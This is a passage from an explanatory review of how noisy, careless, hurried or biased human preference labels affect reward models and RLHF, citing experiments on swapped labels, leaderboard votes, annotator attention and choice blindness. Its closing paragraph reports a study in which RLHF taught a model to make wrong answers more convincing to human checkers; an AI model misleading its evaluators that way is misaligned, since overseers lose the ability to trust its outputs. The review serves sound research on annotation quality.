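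The margin determines how strongly training favors the better answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyze, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(margin / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a margin of 3 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 400, and a margin of 1.49 by about 20. Developers could lower λ to strengthen this effect, but that would not restore the lost distinction between poor and terrible answers.

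The same formula can turn a small shared error into a large one. If a shared habit moves support from 50% to 53%, the margin changes by only 0.12, but with λ = 0.1 this more than triples the odds of the favored answer. The bias toward length seems to follow this pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that longer answers are overrepresented among chosen ones and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew toward length in the data.

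### Random labels and swapped labels

Some studies report the share of labels that are random, and others report the share in which they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. These numbers are easy to confuse. Half of random labels match what the annotator would have chosen after careful reading, so 30% random labels do the same damage as 15% swapped labels.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the formula for swaps. If p is the true support for an answer and ε is the chance that a label gets swapped, the observed support is

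(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

With p = 0.6 and a fraction ε = 0.15 of labels swapped, the observed preference rate is 0.51 + 0.06 = 0.57, the same as with 30% random labels. Swapping half the labels has the same effect as making all of them random, and swapping more than half reverses the preference.

The conversion works only for errors that are unrelated to content. Lowering support from 60% to 42% would require swapping 90% of the labels, but a habit of judging by length has the same effect when it determines 30% of them. Xu and colleagues consider a fixed swap rate unrealistic, so they let it vary with the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to a language model, and how close the rewards are. The conversion also assumes a choice between two options. On a graded scale, a label can be slightly or badly wrong, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out.

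### Experiments with swapped labels

Reward models looked very robust to wrong labels in early experiments. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped labels in four public datasets and reported that accuracy held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which the reward model prefers the answer marked as better. With 30% of the labels swapped, which is equivalent to assigning 60% of them at random, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy.

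These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models held up. Random guessing is right half the time, so a model with an accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of that accuracy even if training on pure noise reduced it to guessing. The model with the lowest result, 79%, was trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and may be closer to guessing than it appears.

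Shen and colleagues also explained why accuracy changes slowly. As they added swaps, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50% without crossing it, as the arithmetic for random errors predicts. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher reward, so a shrinking margin doesn't affect it until the order changes.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of noisy labels on the language model itself. They trained it with DPO and recorded how often its answers beat those of the starting model. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45%, but at 50% it did harm.

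The study added noise by swapping labels at a fixed rate, by making choices between similar answers more random, and by adding random errors to the scores that determined the choices. At equal rates, all three did similar harm to the reward model, and the study concluded that only the rate of noise matters. But none of the three consistently favored one kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't extend to errors that annotators share or that push in a particular direction.

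Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the margin directly. He trained reward models on about 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels swapped, and tested them on 8,552 unchanged pairs. One reward model used DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and the other used Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. He ran each DeBERTa condition five times and each Gemma condition three times, with different random starting points.

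The average margin fell by half at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, according to a curve fitted to the results. These rates are equivalent to about 33% and 65% random labels. Gemma, the larger model, tolerated more noise, but two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and these two also differ in design.

Accuracy changed much less than the margin. For DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where the model was guessing. Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged over the range in which the margin halves. At 20% swaps, DeBERTa had lost more than half its margin but only about a seventh of its accuracy advantage over guessing. By 30% it had lost about a quarter of that advantage, a drop that a careful developer might notice if they had a clean model for comparison.

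Accuracy also understated how many of the model's rankings changed, because new matches with the test labels offset new mismatches. With 10% swaps, DeBERTa ranked the two answers differently from the clean model on 11% of the test pairs, although its accuracy was less than one point lower. Two training runs on identical clean data would probably disagree on some pairs too, so the swaps may not account for all of the 11%.

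Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, selecting pairs by their margin. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left both models' learned preferences largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed them. DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model on 23% of test pairs after the large-margin swaps and 40% after the small-margin swaps, compared with 20% after 30% random swaps. The errors in the selective tests were not independent, since every label in the selected group was wrong.

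This matters for annotation because people are most likely to err on close pairs. Wu argues that the reward model learns disproportionately from these pairs. The result is still somewhat surprising, since a wrong label on a clear pair is more unexpected and initially changes the reward model more. It needs repeating on other datasets before developers use it to decide where to spend their checking budget.

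Random swaps also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 at 10% and 20% swaps and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15 because the rewards had become so similar, while the correlation between the rankings by length and by reward was 0.39. Wu's main text compares this 0.39 with the original 0.16, but these are different measures, so the comparison doesn't show the size of the increase.

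The drift toward long answers is notable because random swaps don't favor them. Swaps weaken the labels' link to length as well as to quality. A plausible explanation is that length is easy for a model to detect and remains usable when noise obscures subtler features. If so, independent annotator errors can still give the reward model a consistent bias.

Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether the smaller margins mattered in use. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the best answer from groups of increasing size, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. The clean model's own picks scored 0.335 higher than a random answer, while those of the model trained with 50% swaps scored no higher. Yet every corrupted model gave its picks higher rewards as the groups grew, so a developer looking only at those rewards would have seen steady progress.

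The clean model is a convenient standard but a weak one, because it was trained on HH-RLHF's existing labels, including the wrong ones. The test measures agreement with that model rather than with people's preferences. Wu's swaps also came on top of the existing errors. If 12% of the original labels were already wrong, swapping a random 16.3% of all labels would bring the share of wrong labels to about 24%, since some swaps would correct a wrong label.

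### Random and malicious votes on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards rank language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes. Each model gets one score, instead of each answer, so leaderboards offer a simple comparison of random and directed errors. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, then the best-known such leaderboard. They treated the existing ranking of 64 models as correct and calculated how the ranks of three models would change if some votes had been random or malicious.

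| Model | Original rank | 10% random votes | 10% malicious votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

With random votes, one model stayed in place, one rose 5 places and one fell 5. Random votes pull all the scores closer together, and chance then decides the order of models that were nearly tied. Another random draw would probably have moved different models. With malicious votes, all three rose, by 4, 11 and 7 places, because every false vote supported the model the attacker wanted to promote.

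A model's rank can shift slightly without any bad votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. In a dataset of 50,000 votes, that is one or two. They searched for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case, but it shows how little separated the top models. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were much more stable.

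Zhao and colleagues also studied what they call arbitrary votes, which people cast when they try their best but the question has no settled answer. Four computer science students compared answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. They had unlimited time, could ask for clarification, and judged aspects such as reasoning and writing style separately. They still agreed poorly. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the highest of 20 scores was 0.27, and five were below zero.

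A careful voter on such a question can therefore look just like someone clicking at random. Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes are not noise, because a near-even split correctly shows that people find two models about equally good.

### Why estimates of noise in public datasets disagree

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF vary widely, and include 39%, 25% and 10–15%. All three are based on some form of disagreement rather than on people checking whether annotators had read the answers.

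The 39% comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are unlikely given a trained classifier's predictions. It flagged 48% of the labels in SHP, another set of human preferences, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

The kind of label probably explains part of this contrast. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice Wu's number of training pairs, which suggests that they treated each answer as a separate item, good if chosen and bad if rejected. A preference label only compares two answers, so a classifier that sees one answer at a time may flag a decent answer that lost to an excellent one, even though the annotator made no mistake. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF avoid this problem because they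 have ratings for individual answers.

Wu's results give another reason to doubt that 39% of the labels are independent errors. No model can predict such errors, so if 39% of the test labels were swapped at random, even a perfect model would agree with only 61% of them. Wu's DeBERTa model, trained on the original labels, agreed with about two-thirds of the test labels.

*RLTHF* (2025) arrives at 25% by training a reward model on all of HH-RLHF and counting the pairs where it preferred the rejected answer. Reversing those labels improved the language models trained on the data, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But the 25% also includes every pair on which a careful annotator's taste differed from the reward model's prediction.

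Wu's estimate of 10–15% starts from a reported agreement of 63% between researchers and the dataset's annotators, but agreement alone doesn't determine the error rate. If the researchers were always right, annotators would be wrong 37% of the time. If both groups made independent mistakes equally often, the rate would be about 25%, and if every difference was a matter of taste, it would be zero. The often-quoted range of 20–40% noisy preferences, which Gao and colleagues compiled from earlier work, has the same weakness because it counts any label that differs from a reference, such as an expert's choice, as noise.

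Taste accounts for much of the disagreement in some datasets. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, examined pairs on which annotators had clearly chosen different answers, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. It attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to factors such as an unclear prompt, the level of detail, the format, or whether the chatbot should have refused. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) concludes from this that annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements.

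That conclusion is a little too confident. The error category in *Diverging Preferences* covers mistakes in the chatbots' answers, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently, not careless annotation. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the answer pairs. Differences in length were the most common cause, appearing in 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Some of those annotators may have wanted more detail, and others may have chosen the longer answer without reading it, but the text of the pair is the same either way.

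A single noise rate therefore gives little guidance on what to do. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical framework that separates item difficulty, annotator bias and passing influences on the judgment, among other sources of variation. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight responses from people who had no real opinion, but train on genuine preferences even when they conflict.

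Automatic estimates can also miss the most harmful errors. If enough annotators always choose the longer answer, a classifier or reward model trained on their labels will learn to predict that choice. On the example pair, it would flag the careful votes for the shorter answer and leave the careless votes for the longer one unflagged. A developer who then reversed the flagged labels would strengthen the length bias while lowering the estimated noise rate.

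## Inattention and good-enough answers

Survey researchers measure inattention mainly with attention checks. Their estimates of careless answering range from a few percent of respondents to more than half, depending on the platform and the measure. People who read a little and settle for an acceptable answer are harder to count because they pass most of these checks.

### How common careless answering is

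The worst recent figures come from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). In *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024), a study of how patients decide whether to share data, the researchers excluded 414 of 621 complete submissions for failing at least two attention checks. They rejected 60% of the MTurk submissions, although they had admitted only workers with 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Approval rates are a weak filter because, as *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out, academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes, so a worker who clicks at random can keep a good record.

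Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) compared several platforms in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*. They paid each person $0.96 on both MTurk and Prolific, a platform geared toward academic research, but a high-quality respondent cost them $4.36 on MTurk and $1.90 on Prolific. Since the platforms added fees of 20% and 30% respectively, these costs imply that about 26% of the MTurk sample and 66% of the Prolific sample counted as high quality. The comparison also covered memory for earlier information and duplicate internet addresses, so respondents could count as low quality for reasons other than inattention.

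Two other studies report attention-check results separately. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports how many of three checks people passed on four platforms. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 108 Prolific workers $15 an hour to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, a task much closer to annotation than a survey is. Eight of the workers failed at least one of three checks.

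| Platform | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | Submissions rejected for failed checks or incoherent text | 60% | *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* |
| MTurk | Respondents not of high quality | about 74% | Douglas and colleagues |
| Prolific | Respondents not of high quality | about 34% | Douglas and colleagues |
| MTurk | Failures per attention check | 24% | *Evaluating mobile-based data collection* |
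| Qualtrics | Failures per attention check | 21% | *Evaluating mobile-based data collection* |
| Pollfish | Failures per attention check | 16% | *Evaluating mobile-based data collection* |
| Prolific | Failures per attention check | 7% | *Evaluating mobile-based data collection* |
| Prolific | People who failed at least one of three checks | 7% | Li and colleagues |

How inattentive a platform's participants appear can depend on the measure. MTurk and Qualtrics participants did about equally badly on the attention checks. But on an infrequency scale, made of items that nearly all attentive people answer the same way, MTurk participants averaged 20.8 out of 44 (lower is better) and Qualtrics participants averaged 4.2.

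Chatbot use now complicates these estimates. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports signs of it in 84% of 49 MTurk participants and 8% of 50 Prolific participants. Chatbot use differs from inattention, but it also lets people complete a survey without reading it.

None of these figures comes from a vendor like Mercor. A contractor who could lose weeks of work has more reason to be careful than someone taking a five-minute survey, but is also more likely to get bored over the many more hours of work. The figures are a reasonable starting point only for open marketplaces.

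### Traces of carelessness

The easiest way to save effort on comparisons is to click the same side every time. If the developer randomizes which answer appears on the left, these clicks have the same effect as coin tosses. If a new model's answers always appear on the right, the same habit favors one model and becomes a shared error.

Annotators who favor one side may still be reading both answers. Wu recalls a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Annotators may lean to one side in the same way when two answers are nearly equal.

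Another common sign of inattention is a run of identical answers, especially on rating scales, where an annotator can leave every slider near the same point. Short runs are weak evidence because they also occur by chance. Over 100 pairs, each shown in random order, about one careful annotator in twelve will pick the same side ten times in a row, so a manager who flags every such run will wrongly accuse many careful people.

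Response times are easier to interpret when they are very short. Survey researchers often use a cutoff of one second per item, after finding that data quality drops when people answer faster than that. A preference pair needs a much higher cutoff. Two answers of 200 words each take more than a minute and a half to read at 250 words per minute, so a choice after ten seconds is suspicious unless one of the answers fails in its first line. A slow response is little evidence of attention, because the annotator may have left the page open.

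Contradictory answers to a repeated item are more direct evidence of inattention, but only if the item is clear. Suppose an annotator has an independent 60% chance of choosing A each time she sees a close pair. She will contradict herself on 48% of repeats, compared with 50% for someone clicking at random. On a pair where she chooses A 95% of the time, she will contradict herself on about 10%. Someone who always clicks left will contradict himself on every repeat where the answers have switched sides, but on none where they have stayed in place.

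Researchers usually combine several signs of inattention. One dataset described in *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) has response times, click counts and an attention check for 1,038 people. Free-text boxes help too, since careless respondents may type a single irrelevant word or copy part of the question.

### Judging by length, formatting and tone

A satisficing annotator leaves few of these traces. She spends a plausible amount of time on each pair, picks each side about equally often, and passes attention checks because she reads enough to notice an instruction. If she always picks the longer answer, she will also be perfectly consistent on repeated pairs. Her labels are wrong on pairs where the longer, neater or more confident answer is the worse one.

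In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to judge the answers and mark their errors. People were less likely to notice factual errors when the tone was more assertive. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Because the study used models from 2023, it is now better evidence about readers than about how current models write.

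Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how surface features related to the scores of 30,049 replies to people's opening messages. Each additional 100 characters was associated with a score about 2.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. Numbered or bulleted lists added 7.2 points, but line breaks subtracted 10.8. Because lists contain line breaks, the estimates imply that a list scored 3.6 points lower than plain text of the same length. Refusals scored 9 points lower than other replies.

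Surface features explained less than 6% of the variation in scores, but the researchers had told the models to write no more than 50 words, which left little room for length to matter. They also didn't adjust for which model wrote each reply, so longer replies may have scored higher because better models wrote them.

A researcher can separate satisficing from a sincere preference for detail only by making the longer answer worse, for instance by adding a false statement or repetition, and seeing which annotators still choose it.

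### Contradictory scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, about 1,400 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface hid the resulting 1-to-100 score to avoid anchoring later scores. PluriHarms used a scale from 0 to 100.

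Software found pairs of similar prompts that one person had scored, and a pair counted as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

Both totals include differences that a careful annotator might intend. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the replies weren't identical, so they may have merited different scores. An appendix also gives a much higher rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs. Those pairs may be mostly PRISM's roughly 42,000 comparisons between different models' replies to the same opening message, which annotators were supposed to score differently.

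The PluriHarms total has a similar problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, a question about the personal details in pupils' records should score higher than one about their grades. In about 106 cases, annotators rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher. The appendix lists these cases as correct, but they also fit the definition of inconsistency used for the 36% figure. A stricter count gives 78 of 673, or 12%. It includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and cases where annotators rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

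In each of the 44 PRISM cases described earlier, the prompt, reply and model were identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case using judgment rather than a fixed rule. They considered the kind of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference.

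| Content | Cases | No real opinion | Judgment formed on the spot | Confusion about the task | Real but unsettled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of taste or advice | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The one unsettled view concerned a chatbot's reply agreeing with a user's claim that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The annotator gave the reply 63 and 85, moderate scores that Ghafouri and colleagues took as a sign of real ambivalence.

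Inattention could explain more than the greetings. One person gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether a geocache can be buried, and Ghafouri and colleagues classified this too as having no real opinion. They recorded inattention or confusion only when a reply was plainly broken, such as one that repeated the user's message. Their count of four cases is therefore closer to a minimum for inattention than an estimate of it.

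Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from separate occasions, which may be wrong for many cases. After the opening message, PRISM showed people two replies from the same model, and a model can produce the same text twice. Several examples, such as a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", clearly come from later in a conversation. The annotator may have had both copies on the screen. If so, the gap arose because the annotator either didn't notice that the texts were identical or felt obliged to pick a winner, not because they changed their mind over time.

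Large gaps between one person's scores for identical replies are also unusual. Kirk and colleagues examined 44 prompts, not selected for disagreement, for which one person had scored identical replies. The median gap was 1 point and the average was 5.8. Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases with gaps of at least 15 points, so their cases show how people contradict themselves, but not how often.

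### Whether inattention explains the contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the annotators had passed attention checks. They also argue that the contradictions depended on the wording and content of the prompts.

The attention checks in PluriHarms are weak evidence that annotators read carefully. Each of the three checks told people to choose a rating within a range, such as 40 to 60, and Li and colleagues removed anyone who failed one. Someone who skips one prompt in five, and moves the slider to a random point on those, would still pass all three checks about 60% of the time. The checks remove people who hardly read at all, but they miss many who read most of the time.

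The dependence on wording and content is better evidence, and three pairs of equivalent prompts allow a rough test of it. The rate of gaps above 30 points was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Suppose people rate some share of prompts at random without reading them. Most people rated the Goldman Sachs questions near zero, so a random rating on one of them would usually create a large gap. Even if random ratings caused every large gap on that pair, they would make up only about 4% of all ratings. At that rate, they would produce large gaps for only 3% or 4% of people on the other two pairs, so they can't explain most of the contradictions there.

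Satisficing could still explain these ratings. An annotator can tell at a glance that a question about an executive's degree is harmless. The reactor requests are technical, and one starts as a request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", with suppressing automatic shutdown coming only later. Someone who stopped reading early might take it for ordinary engineering. One annotator rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0.

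Some annotators may also have seen a real difference between the two requests. The one that mentioned ignoring alarms averaged 80 and the other 65, which suggests many people found the first more worrying. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

### Strict annotators and the 18.6% of verdicts

For their analysis of harm verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

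inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / expected variance in random groups of that annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the ratings vary just as widely whatever the theme, as they would if someone clicked at random. Most annotators averaged below 1, which is further evidence that few clicked at random throughout.

An annotator can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. PluriHarms deliberately includes everything from harmless questions to dangerous requests. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods has made a sensible distinction, but the gap between the two scores raises the variance within the theme.

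The 13-point gap in harm ratings between consistent and inconsistent annotators may arise partly because strict annotators have little room to vary. The ratio partly guards against this because it divides by each annotator's own variance, so if someone uses only the range from 90 to 100, the numerator and denominator are both small.

The upper end of the scale can still distort the ratio. In the example below, each of the strict annotator's ratings is 40 points higher than the lenient annotator's, up to the limit of 100.

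| Annotator | Five prompts about self-harm | Five everyday prompts | Ratio for self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40, 55, 70, 85, 100 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.44 |
| Strict | 80, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 0.12 |

Without the limit, both ratios would be 0.44. The strict annotator looks far more consistent only because three of the ratings are capped at the maximum. The lower limit could have the opposite effect on harmless themes, by crowding a lenient annotator's ratings near zero. Ghafouri and colleagues could check for both effects by analyzing harmful and harmless themes separately. Until someone does, the 13-point gap is poor evidence that lenient annotators were less reliable.

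This matters for the finding that filtering flips 18.6% of majority verdicts. To simulate a small annotation project, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

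Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The 18.6% seems to combine the two comparisons, since 17 + 11 = 28 and 28 of 150 is 18.7%. But the second comparison removes the consistent annotators, so it doesn't show the effect of filtering out inconsistent ones. The better estimate of that effect is 11.3%, or about one verdict in nine.

Even that figure should be compared with a baseline. Li and colleagues chose prompts to emphasize borderline cases, aiming to take 64% of them from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Verdicts on such prompts change easily, so any filter that keeps stricter annotators will change some of them. Dividing the annotators in half at random would show how many verdicts change by chance, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report this comparison.

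### Swapped choices that went unnoticed

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone switches their choice. He recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

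People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the swaps as they happened.

The written reasons show that people who failed to object hadn't always forgotten. Language models sorted the reasons by content, and Wu reports that every classification was checked by hand.

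| What the written reason described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer on the screen | 21.0% |
| Neither answer in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

In about a third of the trials, people defended the answer they had chosen while looking at the other one. They remembered something about their choice but didn't report a mismatch. Nine of the people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some participants may have noticed and preferred not to make trouble, so the 91% figure may overstate how often people missed the swap.

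Other people invented reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One participant had compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and preferred the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer as their choice. It wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". So a written reason can sound thoughtful and refer to details in the text without revealing why the person made the original choice. Reasons for unreported swaps were also similar to ordinary ones in length and writing time.

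The swaps may have been easier to miss because Wu required only a modest difference between the two texts and participants saw just one of them when they wrote their reasons. Many annotation tools, by contrast, keep both answers on the screen.

Participants made their choices before the swap, and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap answers afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong or unstable. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but stay silent produce the same corrupted training signal as people who miss it. That would be true only if a software error had recorded the wrong answer and the developer relied on annotators to catch it. Asking annotators to confirm their earlier choices would probably catch few such errors.

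The only result about the original choices is that they agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, a little better than chance. Like other agreement rates, this doesn't measure how many choices were careless. To find out whether the choices were stable, Wu would have to show people the same pairs again without a swap, which he leaves to future work.

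## Time pressure and fatigue

An annotator can read every pair and still label badly because she decides too quickly or has worked too long. A hurried annotator needs more time or a reason to use the time she has, while a tired one needs rest.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists describe the tradeoff between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets out a simple version for a choice between two options:

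1. The person spends some time taking in the options.
2. She then accumulates evidence about which is better. The evidence fluctuates at random, but on average it moves toward the better option at a rate m, which is higher when the options differ more.
3. She stops when the evidence for either option reaches a threshold a, and chooses that option. A cautious person has a high threshold.

The chance that she chooses the better option is

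1 / (1 + e^(−2am))

and her mean decision time, not counting the time in step 1, is

(a / m) × tanh(am)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as am grows. The units of time are arbitrary.

Suppose m is 0.5. With a threshold of 2, she is right 88% of the time and takes 3.05 units on average. If she lowers the threshold to 1, she is right 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units. This cuts her decision time by 70% and her accuracy by 15 points. The table shows how much accuracy she loses by hurrying on different pairs.

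| Difference between the answers | Careful (a = 2) | Hurried (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (m = 0.1) | 60% right in 3.95 units | 55% right in 1.00 |
| Moderate (m = 0.5) | 88% right in 3.05 units | 73% right in 0.92 |
| Large (m = 2) | almost 100% right in 1.00 unit | 98% right in 0.48 |

Hurrying barely lowers accuracy on obvious pairs, so a manager who checks only those pairs will miss the hurrying. The formula for accuracy is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward multiplied by 2a, where a is the threshold. Halving the threshold therefore halves the margin that a reward model learns. The hurried annotator is the same as the annotator in the effort model who judges every pair less sharply.

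### Why pay per task rewards haste

An annotator paid a fixed amount per pair earns more by finishing more pairs. At the lower threshold, the annotator in the example finishes 3.3 times as many per hour. Even if the buyer paid only for correct labels, she would earn 2.7 times as much.

Reading time weakens this incentive. If she needs two units to read each pair, a judgment takes 5.05 units with care and 2.92 in a hurry, so hurrying multiplies her earnings by only 1.7. But she can save even more time by not reading the pairs, which would make her careless as well as hasty.

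*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) paid Prolific workers $1.75 per preference judgment and allotted seven minutes for each, which comes to $15 an hour. Someone who took two minutes would earn $52.50 an hour. Each person could judge at most three examples, so working at that pace would save them at most about 15 minutes, while a contractor who judges pairs all week has much more to gain from rushing.

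### Experiments on speed and accuracy

Very fast labeling can work when the task is to recognize something. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, showed MTurk workers images for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a target such as a dog. Workers typically reacted about 0.4 seconds late, after several more images had passed. The researchers therefore showed the same images to five workers in different random orders and used the typical delay to estimate which image each keypress referred to.

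This fast method was correct on 97% of the images it flagged, the same share as when three workers labeled at their own pace of 1.7 seconds per image, and it used about a tenth of the working time. It found 81% of the images it should have flagged, compared with 96% at the normal pace, but using ten workers closed that gap and still took only a fifth of the time. The researchers had told workers to expect mistakes, and workers didn't report a significantly heavier workload.

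The method also worked on short texts. Workers saw articles of about 105 words and pressed a key if the article was about a given topic. Each article appeared for two seconds, instead of the 14 seconds workers took at their own pace. Precision hardly changed, but the share of relevant articles they found fell from 94% to 81%.

Workers missed far more images at high speed when Krishna and colleagues asked them to react to images without a dog. At a tenth of a second per image, they found only 31% of these, compared with 94% when they looked for dogs. Workers may be able to spot a dog at a glance, but they have to search the whole image to rule one out. Judging a chatbot's answer is often like the harder task, because an annotator has to read the whole answer to know that it contains no false claims. In the dog task and similar ones, 72% of the images workers overlooked were atypical examples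 of their category, so rushed annotators may miss unusual cases more often than ordinary ones.

In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), people classified images under viewing limits of up to 2.5 seconds. Their accuracy was good and didn't fall substantially during the test. Many preferred the shorter limits.

Time matters more when people have to evaluate what they read. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of material better than people under a tight limit. Extra time doesn't always help much, though. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports a pilot in which crowdworkers answered questions about a text within 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Some who also had to read arguments for the possible answers complained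 that 60 seconds was too short, but raising the limit to 90 seconds improved accuracy only slightly. Longer limits helped most when people saw the text alone.

People who choose to spend longer are not necessarily more accurate. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labeling, the time workers spent correlated at 0.23 with the share of correct labels they found and at 0.04 with the share of their labels that were correct. This is weak evidence about time limits, because a slow worker may be careful, distracted or a slow reader.

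In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. Everyone had a time limit, so the study doesn't show how many of these mistakes more time would have prevented.

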